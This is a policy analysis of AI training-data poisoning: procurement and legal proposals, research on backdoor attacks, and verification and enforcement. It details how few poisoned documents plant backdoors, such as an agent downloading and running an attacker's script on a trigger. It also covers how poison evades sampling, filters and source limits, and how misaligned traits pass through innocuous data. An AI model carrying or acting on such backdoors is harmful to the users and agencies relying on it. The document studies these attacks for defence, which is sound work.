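The most direct proposal on provenance is in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a public comment to the NIST centre that works on AI standards. In it, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, asks the Commerce Department to make all agencies "require an AI bill of materials as condition of procurement for AI vendors". The bill of materials would cover the provenance of data, the model's lineage (which earlier models it was built from) and any third-party integrators.

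The allied cyber agencies already tell organisations to require such a list. The think tank's proposal would also bar vendors without one from selling to the government. Like the agencies, the think tank doesn't specify how detailed the list must be, and its comment proposes no penalty for a false one.

Its reasons for the list go beyond data integrity. The main example is software trained on datasets with heavy Chinese state influence, which would carry censorship and propaganda into American agencies. That is a legitimate worry, but a censored newspaper archive can be exactly what its publisher released, in which case its integrity is intact. A bill of materials works much better against this problem than against poisoning, because a buyer can recognise a dataset by name, but a respectable name wouldn't reveal 400 bad pages inside the dataset.

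The think tank also warns about backdoors in models, which it defines much as NIST does, and points out that federal agencies read huge numbers of documents from outsiders, any of which could contain a trigger. But both of its examples involve ordinary software rather than backdoors trained into a model. BRICKSTORM, its example of Chinese hackers using backdoors, is malicious software in business computer systems. ClawHub is an online marketplace for add-ons to AI agents, where a security firm found 824 harmful or unauthorised add-ons among roughly 10,700. A list of components might help a lot with malicious add-ons, since an agency could check it for known bad ones, but the ClawHub figure doesn't measure how common poisoned training data is.

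The example closest to real poisoning is "Pravda", a Russian network that publishes disinformation in bulk and, according to the think tank, has changed how language models present foreign affairs. If developers trained on its pages, this was data poisoning, and a better real-world case than any the allied agencies cited in their guidance. However, the comment also uses "data poisoning" for false pages that a trained model finds while searching the web, and it doesn't establish which happened here. Either way, the network published its own pages without altering a dataset or hijacking a website, so hashes and signatures would not have helped.

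Another of the think tank's recommendations might do more for training data than the list. The think tank wants NIST to update its secure software framework, SP 800-218, for AI agents, and federal purchasing rules to make compliance mandatory. It also says the AI version, SP 800-218A, leaves serious gaps in supply chain controls for weights and training data. The administration was moving in the opposite direction. About six weeks before the comment, which is dated 9 March 2026, the White House withdrew the government-wide attestation rule that drew on the same framework.

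Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a federal frontier AI law should let agencies "initiate formal standard setting processes and hold companies to those standards", starting from practices the industry has already committed to. This would address the main weakness of the state laws, which is that each company writes its own framework. An agency could apply a precise rule to every frontier developer, such as Britain's requirement to record the address and download time of scraped pages.

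| Proposal | Who would have to act | What they would have to show | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for Defense of Democracies | Companies selling AI to federal agencies | A list with data provenance and model lineage | No list, no sale |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Companies covered by a federal frontier AI law | Compliance with standards that an agency sets | The agency |
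| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers of advanced AI | Their infrastructure, and a system that passes federal review | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| Dean and Welch's copyright bill | Developers that receive a subpoena | Which copyrighted works they trained on | Administrative subpoena |

### The case for duties on frontier developers

The main argument is that many products inherit the flaws of one model. If 2,000 companies build on the same foundation model and that model has a backdoor, all 2,000 products may have it. Those companies can't check the pre-training data because only the developer has it, but one good check by the developer could cover all of their products. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies adds that AI agents now pass work to one another, so corrupted data in one system can spread to others before people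 notice.

Current European and American rules mostly place responsibility on the seller of the finished product, often a small firm that downloaded another developer's model. The EU's Code of Practice calls for the largest developers to check their training data for tampering, but signing it is voluntary.

Such a duty would also reach few companies, because the state laws apply only above a revenue threshold of $500 million, and businesses that large can afford a data security team. California's legislature found that not all developers voluntarily reported their safety practices consistently or sufficiently, so it made reporting mandatory. The same argument would apply to data, about which developers publish even less.

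### The case against

There is no agreed test for poisoned data. If a law limited poisoned documents to 0.001% of a training set, an inspector would have to recognise them in order to count them, and the impossibility results in NIST's taxonomy suggest that nobody can reliably do that from the data alone. A developer could be fined for missing documents that no known method would have found, or could pass an inspection that didn't establish whether the limit had been met.

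This is a strong objection to a duty to have clean data, but a much weaker one to a duty to take specific steps, such as recording every source or verifying hashes where a publisher provides them. An inspector can check whether a company took those steps without knowing whether the data is poisoned, but a company could comply fully and still train a poisoned model.

Another objection is that disclosure helps attackers. If developers had to publish their sources in detail, anyone planning split-view poisoning would have more lists of addresses to search for lapsed domains. Publishing a filter's exact settings would be worse, since an attacker could test versions of a poisoned page against them until one passed.

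The state laws already contain a reasonable answer to this objection. A developer may redact its published documents to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets, as long as it explains the redaction where it can and keeps the full text for five years. In Illinois, the auditor sees the unredacted version but may have to read it on the developer's premises without taking notes. A duty on training data could work the same way: an inspector would get the details, and the public would get only a summary. The objection is stronger against laws like AB 2013, whose purpose is publication.

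Provenance requirements also burden developers, especially those who give their models away. California's legislature said that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the thresholds in the state laws do protect those companies. But a purchasing condition like the one the Foundation for Defense of Democracies proposed has no threshold. If a small vendor builds on a free model from a university group that kept poor records, it can't fill in the line for data provenance. The vendor will probably switch to a commercial model whose developer supplies the paperwork, even though that model's data may be no cleaner.

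Exempting small and open developers has its own drawback, because their models are also widely reused. A poisoned free model below the threshold could end up in hundreds of products, and no frontier law would apply to it.

The burden depends on what the duty requires. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for all five billion images in LAION-5B would fit in 160 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold. Addresses and download times would take several times more space, but still far less than the hundreds of terabytes needed for the images themselves. A volunteer project could keep those records if it started when it first downloaded the data. But even the richest developers can't review the content of five billion images by hand.

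## Would the recommended controls stop the attacks that have been demonstrated?

The recommended controls mostly would not stop these attacks if the data was already poisoned when the developer collected it. Hashes and signatures work well against changes made after the data is published. But researchers have built poisoned datasets that get past sample checks, content filters and ordinary performance tests, and that work despite large amounts of clean data. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones frontier developers sell, and many planted quite simple behaviours, so they are better evidence about which controls can fail than about how often real attacks would succeed.

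### Outnumbering the poison with clean data

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise using clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples. They took this advice from an online guide by OWASP, a software-security community. The advice is based on the assumption that the proportion of poisoned examples determines whether an attack works.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They trained larger models on more clean text, with the largest getting over 20 times as much as the smallest.

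Each poisoned document started with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The team measured this with perplexity, roughly how surprising each word of a text is, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by over 200 at every model size.

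For the largest models, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, and the extra clean data gave no visible protection. The team also used fine-tuning to plant a phrase that made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate.

However, gibberish is easy to teach. Souly and colleagues also got a model to switch from English to German, but they left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. They didn't put their pre-trained models through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

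Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up both questions a year later in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters to work as agents that type commands into a computer. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily appear on a real customer's machine. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker. With 0.1% of the pre-training text poisoned, the largest model did this at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts.

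That took about 500,000 documents, though, not 250. With 2,500 documents and a different trigger, a string of unusual punctuation marks, the success rate was only 1.4%, and that result comes from a single training run. The figure of 250 comes from experiments on one simple behaviour and does not apply to every backdoor.

### When clean data makes the attack stronger

More clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 600 requests to name a bird. Every request included the name Michael, and every answer was a bird name that nobody has used since the 19th century. When someone called Michael asked the model general questions, about 8% of its answers sounded as if they came from the 19th century. When the team added 20,000 similar requests from James and Alice, answered with bird names still in use, the figure rose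 to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for other names.

The likely explanation is that the clean examples settle an ambiguity. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael and the task of naming a bird always appear together, so the model can attribute the old-fashioned answers to the task. The clean examples contain the same task without the old-fashioned answers, which leaves the name as the only thing that can explain them. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

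*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is about 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

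This is a problem for the official advice, because the agencies suggest getting the extra data through augmentation, which means making small variations of existing examples. Variations of clean examples are the closely matching kind. A developer who can't tell which examples are poisoned would also make variations of those, increasing the number of poisoned examples.

Clarke and colleagues tested only small language models and only fine-tuning, so their result may not carry over to pre-training. Clean data does weaken some other attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted hidden preferences through fine-tuning data and found that the percentage of poisoned examples mattered, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. A developer who doesn't know which attack they face can't tell whether more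 clean data will help, do nothing or make things worse. Adding clean data is reasonable to try against crude sabotage, but I would not count it as a defence against backdoors.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

If the training that follows pre-training reliably removed backdoors, many of the other controls would matter less. The evidence is mixed.

In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor survived all three kinds of later training. For the file-path trigger, the success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after fine-tuning on clean examples, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment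 in which attackers poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data in pursuit of four goals. Three of the attacks measurably persisted through later training, but the fourth, which aimed to make the model ignore its safety rules, did not persist as strongly.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite for planted opinions, such as a preference for one vaccine maker over another. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the text moved the preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training switched off a backdoor that had worked over 90% of the time.

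One possible reason for the difference is that clean fine-tuning data contains many ordinary questions, which can correct a general opinion, but rarely contains the trigger. That doesn't explain the last result, so there must be other reasons too.

It is also unclear how these attacks would affect frontier models. Hu and colleagues expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but could not afford to test this. Draganov and colleagues found that their fine-tuning attack affected more of its targets as the model grew from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters.

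### Sampling and source limits

China's standards have people check a random sample of at least 4,000 items. If a collection of *N* documents contains *k* poisoned ones, the chance that a sample of *n* documents misses them all is roughly

(1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*nk*/*N*)

With 250 poisoned documents in a collection of one million, *nk*/*N* is 1, and the chance is about 37%. The table shows how the chance changes as the collection grows.

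| Documents in the collection | Chance that a sample of 4,000 misses all 250 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 12,000 |
| 10 million | 90% | 120,000 |
| 100 million | 99% | 1.2 million |
| 1 billion | 99.9% | 12 million |

The largest training set used by Souly and colleagues had 260 billion tokens. If its documents were on average as long as the poisoned ones, it contained about 155 million documents, and a sample of 4,000 would have missed every poisoned one more than 99% of the time. One person working full time and spending a minute on each document would take about ten years to check 1.2 million.

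Even if a poisoned document turned up in the sample, the collection would still pass, because one bad item isn't enough to fail it. The software check covers at least 10% of the data, so it would scan about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents in a collection of one million, but it looks for prohibited content, not poison.

The 5% limit for each source has the same weakness. An attacker with 50 websites of 1,000 pages each could poison five pages on every site, or 0.5% of each site's content, which is a tenth of the limit.

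The attacker may not need a website. Graf and colleagues simulated an attack in which software posts comments on other people's pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a sample from Common Crawl. In the simulation, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters of an open training pipeline. At these rates, about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tried would put a planted comment into the training data, so getting 250 in would take roughly 190,000 pages. That is a lot of spam, but automated tools could post it. Each poisoned comment would then sit on an ordinary page, and hardly any source would come near 5%.

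All these limits are close to useless for finding a few hundred poisoned documents.

### Inspecting the content

The anomaly detection that the agencies recommend works against poisoned data that looks unusual. Draganov and colleagues tried two such filters on a dataset where the trigger was the odd word "BadMagick", and both caught every poisoned example. The gibberish documents used by Souly and colleagues should also be fairly easy to spot. Removing 150 of the 250 should be enough to stop the attack, since 100 were too few in their experiments, though an attacker could plant 1,000 instead.

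Poison is harder to stop when it reads like normal text. Many of the documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment were ordinary technical prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine fix that happened to mention the file path and the download command. These worked much better than imitation chat transcripts, which had a success rate of only 3.2% for the same trigger in the largest model. Graf and colleagues used a language model to rewrite poisoned text, because some developers now rewrite their data this way to improve it. The rewriting removed the gibberish attacks but kept about two thirds of the planted false claims.

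The hardest case for inspection is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has nothing visibly to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, describe the effect, which they first reported in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025. The basic experiment goes like this:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model to love owls.
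2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a "student", which is a fresh copy of the same model, on the lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal. It names the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

The same thing happened with a more harmful trait. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, which made it behave badly in general, and had it write number lists. They removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, so a reviewer reading the lists would have found nothing to object to. About 10% of the student's answers to harmless questions were still malicious or otherwise misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in the control models.

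Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student had the same base model, or one that behaved almost identically. They also proved that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, one small training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher. If the target is fine-tuning a public model, an attacker can download the same one. Matching the target's model is much harder if the target is training a new one from scratch.

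Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later found transfer between different models too, but it was usually far weaker. Among student models that clearly picked up a preference, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when both models were the same and 0.8 points when they had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats led another copy of Qwen to name cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, but a Llama model did so in only a few percent. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a learned skill, counting letters, passed to the same model but not to a different one. The traits in the original study were also simple, a limitation its authors acknowledge, according to Nature Asia.

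Draganov and colleagues got around the condition by using short English answers instead of numbers. Their teacher model secretly favoured a target such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and they removed every answer that hinted at it. The preference still passed to models from several other companies. They then asked a language model to filter the data and told it exactly how the attack worked and what the target was, which is more help than a real defender could expect. It flagged less than 6% of the examples. After training on the filtered data, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism as its favourite in 66% of its answers, compared with 64% when the team removed a tenth of the data at random. Rewriting every answer with another model lowered the rate to 44%.

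I think this is the strongest evidence against relying on inspection, but the attack demands a lot from the attacker. Every example was poisoned in the main experiments, and half were in the version with a trigger. A dishonest data vendor could do this much more easily than a stranger who edits a few web pages. The team also didn't formally test whether human reviewers could see a pattern.

Inspecting a batch on its own can also miss effects that appear only when the batch is mixed with other data. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on 5,000 number lists written by a teacher model that always answered in German. All the requests came from "Michael", and the student never answered him in German. After the team mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists, the student answered him in German 72% of the time. A developer who quarantined the 5,000 lists, as the Australian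 guidance on supply chains recommends, and trained a test model on them would have declared them harmless.

Better inspection may be possible. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that detected and prevented subliminal transfer in the tasks tested. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that wrote it. That seems sensible to me, because it is much easier to detect a preference for owls by questioning the teacher model than by inspecting the lists of numbers it wrote.

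### Gradual drift and abrupt attacks

The agencies' rule of thumb is that slow changes in a model's performance suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack, but a backdoor may cause neither. Suppose a model gets 95% of its answers right, one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and every triggered answer is wrong. Its measured accuracy falls from 95% to 94.9999%. No one would notice that drop on a chart, and a test with 10,000 prompts would almost certainly not contain the trigger.

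Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning in experiments by Hu and colleagues. After pre-training, their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned models also never produced the malicious command on a set of ordinary command-line tasks.

If the backdoor is present when the model goes into service, performance doesn't change, because there was never a clean version to compare against. Performance changes abruptly only when somebody uses the trigger, and by then the attack is under way.

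The rule makes more sense for bulk corruption. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a model predicts clean text steadily worse as the share of corrupted training data rises. But they measured this by comparing each poisoned model with a matching model trained on clean data, and a developer with one very expensive model has no matching model to compare it with.

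The rule can also raise false alarms. One of the agencies' own examples of drift, a data supplier switching from miles to kilometres, would be a very abrupt change. So an abrupt change is a good reason to investigate, but a steady chart is not evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

The main advantage of hashes and signatures is that they work without anyone having to recognise poisoned data. But they only help if someone made a trustworthy hash of the data before the attacker tampered with it.

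| Attack | Would hashes or signatures stop it? | What a provenance record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Someone buys an expired domain and swaps the pictures | Yes, if the publisher made hashes and the developer enforces them | A list of everything from that domain |
| An employee secretly changes stored training files | Yes, unless the employee can also sign the change | Who signed the change, and when |
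| Someone edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot | No, because the snapshot already contains the edit | The snapshot date, for comparison with later versions |
| Someone posts poisoned comments on many websites | No, because no approved earlier copy exists | The addresses of the affected pages |
| A vendor sells poisoned fine-tuning data | No, because the vendor signs the poisoned files | The vendor's name and, if recorded, the model that wrote the data |

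The controls in the first two rows are worth having. Enforcing hashes would stop the $60 attack on image datasets, the cheapest attack demonstrated so far, but it would also exclude many harmless images. Signed revisions are similarly effective against an insider.

For the other three attacks, the provenance record is mainly useful afterwards, for finding and removing other data from the same source. This works less well if the attacker used a different site for every page.

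Removing poisoned data doesn't repair a model that has already learned from it. Graf and colleagues warn that the model may have to be retrained from scratch. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch to German, and found that further training on clean data slowly weakened it, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it. Provenance records shorten the search for poisoned data but don't reduce the retraining needed to repair the model.

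A developer can also use provenance before training. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to check for new comments. For data written by a model, the findings on subliminal learning suggest recording which model wrote it and what that model was built from, since the web address and time of download would not show this.

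### Using the controls together

The agencies could fairly reply that they never meant any of these controls to work alone. They don't say so outright in the May 2025 guidance, but they list several measures for most of the risks. Draganov and colleagues also want developers to combine provenance, checks on whole datasets and audits of the finished model.

Combining controls helps a lot if they fail for different reasons. If three independent checks each miss one attack in ten, together they miss one in a thousand. But the recommended controls share some blind spots. Suppose an attacker publishes 2,500 normal-looking pages on websites they own, and a developer collects them along with 100 million others. Hashes don't expose the attack because the pages have no earlier version to compare against. A sample of 4,000 pages misses all the poisoned ones about 90% of the time. The poisoned pages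 pass a content filter because they read like ordinary prose, and the finished model does as well on its tests as a clean one. Adding a fifth check of the same sort wouldn't help much.

Auditing the finished model is a different kind of check, and results so far are mixed. When Draganov and colleagues questioned their poisoned models directly, a judge model flagged a problem every time, but it also flagged the clean model 30% of the time. The judge did substantially worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

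Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to watch what the model does. Whatever the trigger is, their backdoored agent has to run a command that downloads a script. A system that blocks such commands, or asks a person first, would stop the attack without anyone having to find the poison. NIST's advice to treat a large model as an untrusted part of the system is consistent with this approach. But blocking commands doesn't help when the harm is in the answer itself, as with slightly biased advice or a subtle flaw in code, because there is no suspicious action to block.

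## Who can check compliance, and what happens if a developer fails?

Usually only the developer can check its training data, and few of the measures carry a penalty for failing to protect it. Most of the existing penalties are for missing paperwork or broken promises. The table shows the main measures as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Wording | Evidence | Who checks | Penalty |
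|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied agencies' guidance | Nobody | Should | Supplier's certification, if the buyer asks | The buyer | None |
| UK code | Nobody | Shall | Address and download time of scraped data | Nobody in particular | None |
| SP 800-53 controls | US agencies, and contractors through their contracts | Shall, with blanks for the agency to fill in | Assessment of each control | The agency's assessors | No approval to run the system |
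| GSA's AI clause | Contractors whose contracts include it | Shall | Notices of incidents and model changes (June draft) | The agency | Breach of contract |
| Defence act, section 1513 | Defence AI contractors, eventually | Rules not published | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| EU Article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Shall, "where appropriate" | Technical documentation | The provider, then regulators | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
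| EU Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Shall | Safety framework, if they signed the Code of Practice | The AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Chinese standards | Public services that have to file | Shall for sampling, should for poisoning tests | Assessment report | The provider or a firm it hires, then regulators | Warning, order to correct, suspension |
| State frontier laws | Large frontier developers | Shall, but not about data | Published framework | The state, plus an auditor in Illinois from 2028 | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
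| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Shall | Public summary of the data | No agency named | Probably up to $2,500 per violation |

A precise rule isn't always binding. The UK code has a very precise rule on web data, but any company can ignore it, even though the code uses the word "shall" throughout. Article 15(5) will carry large fines but is vague. China comes closest to having rules that are both precise and binding, but its numerical limits apply to prohibited content.

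Enforcing a rule also requires someone who can tell whether a company has followed it. They can rely on a supplier's signed statement, audit the company's records, test the finished model, or ask for cryptographic proof that the model was trained on the stated data.

### Signed statements and company records

A supplier's attestation takes little effort to produce, and it gives the buyer someone to hold responsible if the statement is false. But it is only as reliable as the signer's knowledge. A vendor that bought 50,000 labelled examples from a subcontractor can sign in good faith without knowing who labelled them.

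Software can make such statements more reliable. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that creates an AI bill of materials during training by hashing every file and linking the hashes in a signed record. If the buyer trusts whoever runs the platform, it can rely on this record to include datasets that a supplier might leave out of a form completed months later.

An auditor with access to the company's records can also recompute hashes, ask where selected items came from, and read the logs of failed checks. Her main problem is data that the company left out of its records. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that it is very hard to verify that a developer has reported all its data unless the checker already knows what to look for.

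After an attack becomes public, a regulator can know which documents to look for. Shen and colleagues describe "membership access", in which an outsider submits a document and the developer says whether it was in the training data. If researchers published a list of 400 poisoned pages, a regulator could send it to every large developer and learn which models were trained on those pages, without seeing anyone's full dataset. Shen and colleagues propose membership access for privacy and copyright, but it would work at least as well for detecting poisoned data. According to their paper, no current policy requires developers to answer such queries.

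Even a yes-or-no answer depends on what counts as a match. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. A search for the original wording would then find nothing, even though the false claims were still in the data. The regulator would also have to trust the answer or get access to the data to verify it.

### Testing the finished model

An independent tester can examine a model without the company's records, so trade secrecy is much less of an obstacle. But a model's output is poor evidence of what its developer trained it on. A model can memorise a document and never reproduce it, and Shen and colleagues cite research in which language models completed, word for word, passages that did not appear in their training data. A tester therefore can't prove that a suspicious sentence was in the dataset by getting the model to produce it, or rule it out by failing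 to.

Tests are most useful once somebody has found a trigger phrase, because testers can then try it on any model on the market, including models from companies that would never share their files. Without the phrase, passing a test mainly shows that the model behaves well on the questions in that test.

### Proving which data a model came from

In principle, a developer could prove that its model was trained on a particular dataset and no other. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) named this problem "Proof-of-Training-Data" and proposed a first set of tools for it in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*.

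The obvious method is to train the model again and compare the results. But a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined, and small hardware differences mean that two runs never produce exactly the same weights anyway. Choi and colleagues wanted something much cheaper, which works roughly like this:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes into one number, the seed. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the data.
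2. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Most developers of large models do this already.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the verifier the data, the training code and the checkpoints.
4. The verifier recomputes the seed, tests whether the checkpoints fit the claimed data, and retrains a few segments of the run that look suspicious.

The seed is

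*s* = H(H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), …, H(*d*ₙ), *r*)

where *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the training items, H is a hash function and *r* is a small random number that the developer picks. Changing a single bit of one item gives a different seed, and so a completely different order. A developer that trained on one dataset and later claims to have used another would have to explain why its checkpoints don't fit the new order.

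The test of the checkpoints relies on a quirk of training. Just after a model has trained on an item, it predicts that item unusually well, and the effect then fades. The verifier measures this as

*M* = (average error on unseen items) − (error on this item)

and *M* should jump at the first checkpoint after the item's place in the order. If the developer made up a checkpoint, the jump is missing. The verifier can sample 1% of the data, which brings the cost of these tests to about 1.3% of the original training run, not counting any retraining.

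Choi and colleagues tried this on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. In one test they acted as a dishonest developer and secretly added computer code to one of 18 segments, making up 5% of that segment's data. The memory test didn't detect the code, because a verifier can't test for items it doesn't know about. But the model's weights had changed by a suspiciously large amount during that segment, and retraining the segment exposed the discrepancy.

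That is a good result against a developer that hides a large dataset, but it helps much less against poisoning. The hidden code came to about 25 million tokens, roughly 60 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a simple backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect small additions or inserted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

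A more basic problem is that the method is designed to catch a developer that lies about its data, but in most poisoning attacks the developer is the victim. If it unknowingly trained on a dataset that contained an attacker's pages, even a perfect proof would only confirm that the model came from exactly that dataset. The proof would still help investigators later, because they could trust the list of data they were searching.

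### Proofs that keep the data secret

The verifier in Choi and colleagues' scheme has to see the data, code and weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. More recent work mostly uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove to a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

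*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, calls proving training substantially harder than proving that a finished model gave a certain answer. In ZkAudit, one system it covers, the developer first commits to its dataset and weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and proves that the weights resulted from training. Auditors can later ask questions about the contents. They could, for example, ask whether any item came from a domain that somebody has since hijacked, which makes ZkAudit one of the more promising designs for detecting poisoning.

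The obstacle is how long the proofs take to generate. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an older kind of image-recognition network. At that speed, proving all 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run above would take about six months, and frontier models are vastly larger.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a model's test results instead of its training. The developer commits to the finished model, the auditor then picks the test questions, and the developer proves how well the committed model did on them. This stops the developer from tuning the model to the test or showing the auditor a different model. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds, and the auditor can check the proof in under half a second. The proof doesn't cover the training data,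 so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger will miss a backdoor here too.

Other researchers have aimed to prove a narrower claim about data. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to an authorised dataset without proving every training step, and would mainly be used in fields like healthcare. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) does something similar for fine-tuning, and warns that verification is "hollow without credible claims about the data", a caveat that applies to all of this work.

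Hardware might eventually make such proofs cheaper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes features of Nvidia's H100 chip that let a remote party verify its firmware, and a proposal for chips that would save and hash snapshots of the weights during training. It concludes that proofs of training still need research. Today's commercial systems also weren't built to withstand a hostile government with physical access to the chips, a gap the paper calls substantial but narrowing.

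### The enforcement record

Most of the measures in the table couldn't have led to a penalty so far, because they are either voluntary or not yet in force. The exceptions are federal contracts, California's two laws, the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and the Chinese filing system. The EU rules have carried fines only since August, and penalties under the Chinese system may never become public.

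One law in that group, California's AB 2013, has already been challenged in court, though over disclosure rather than poisoning. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in late 2025 to stop him from enforcing it. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports that xAI asked for a preliminary injunction in January 2026, arguing that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protections, was too vague, and took valuable information without compensation. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments.

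The judge refused the injunction in March. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the order, in which the judge faulted xAI for resorting to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed, and California replied that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

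The law at issue requires only a high-level summary, not a list of individual works. If a developer will go to a federal appeals court over a summary, regulators should expect much stronger resistance to disclosing the complete data, code and checkpoints that Choi and colleagues' method requires.

Even if California wins, enforcing the law will be awkward. Shen and colleagues note that AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it. The attorney general would probably have to use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue too, but only if the lack of disclosure itself cost them money, and they can't collect penalties. A bank that lost money because of a poisoned model would have to show that a missing summary caused the loss, which seems nearly impossible.

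A company may also reasonably decide to say little about its data, because a full description gives copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit that could cost far more than the penalty. Its customers would then be unable to tell whether a newly discovered poisoned dataset affects them.

### How voluntary guidance can have legal effect

A company can ignore the cyber agencies' guidance without breaking any law, but a lawyer may still bring it up after something goes wrong.

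In an American negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Published guidance can serve as evidence of what a careful company would have done, but it doesn't decide the question. A defendant can be found negligent even if nobody else took the precaution. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

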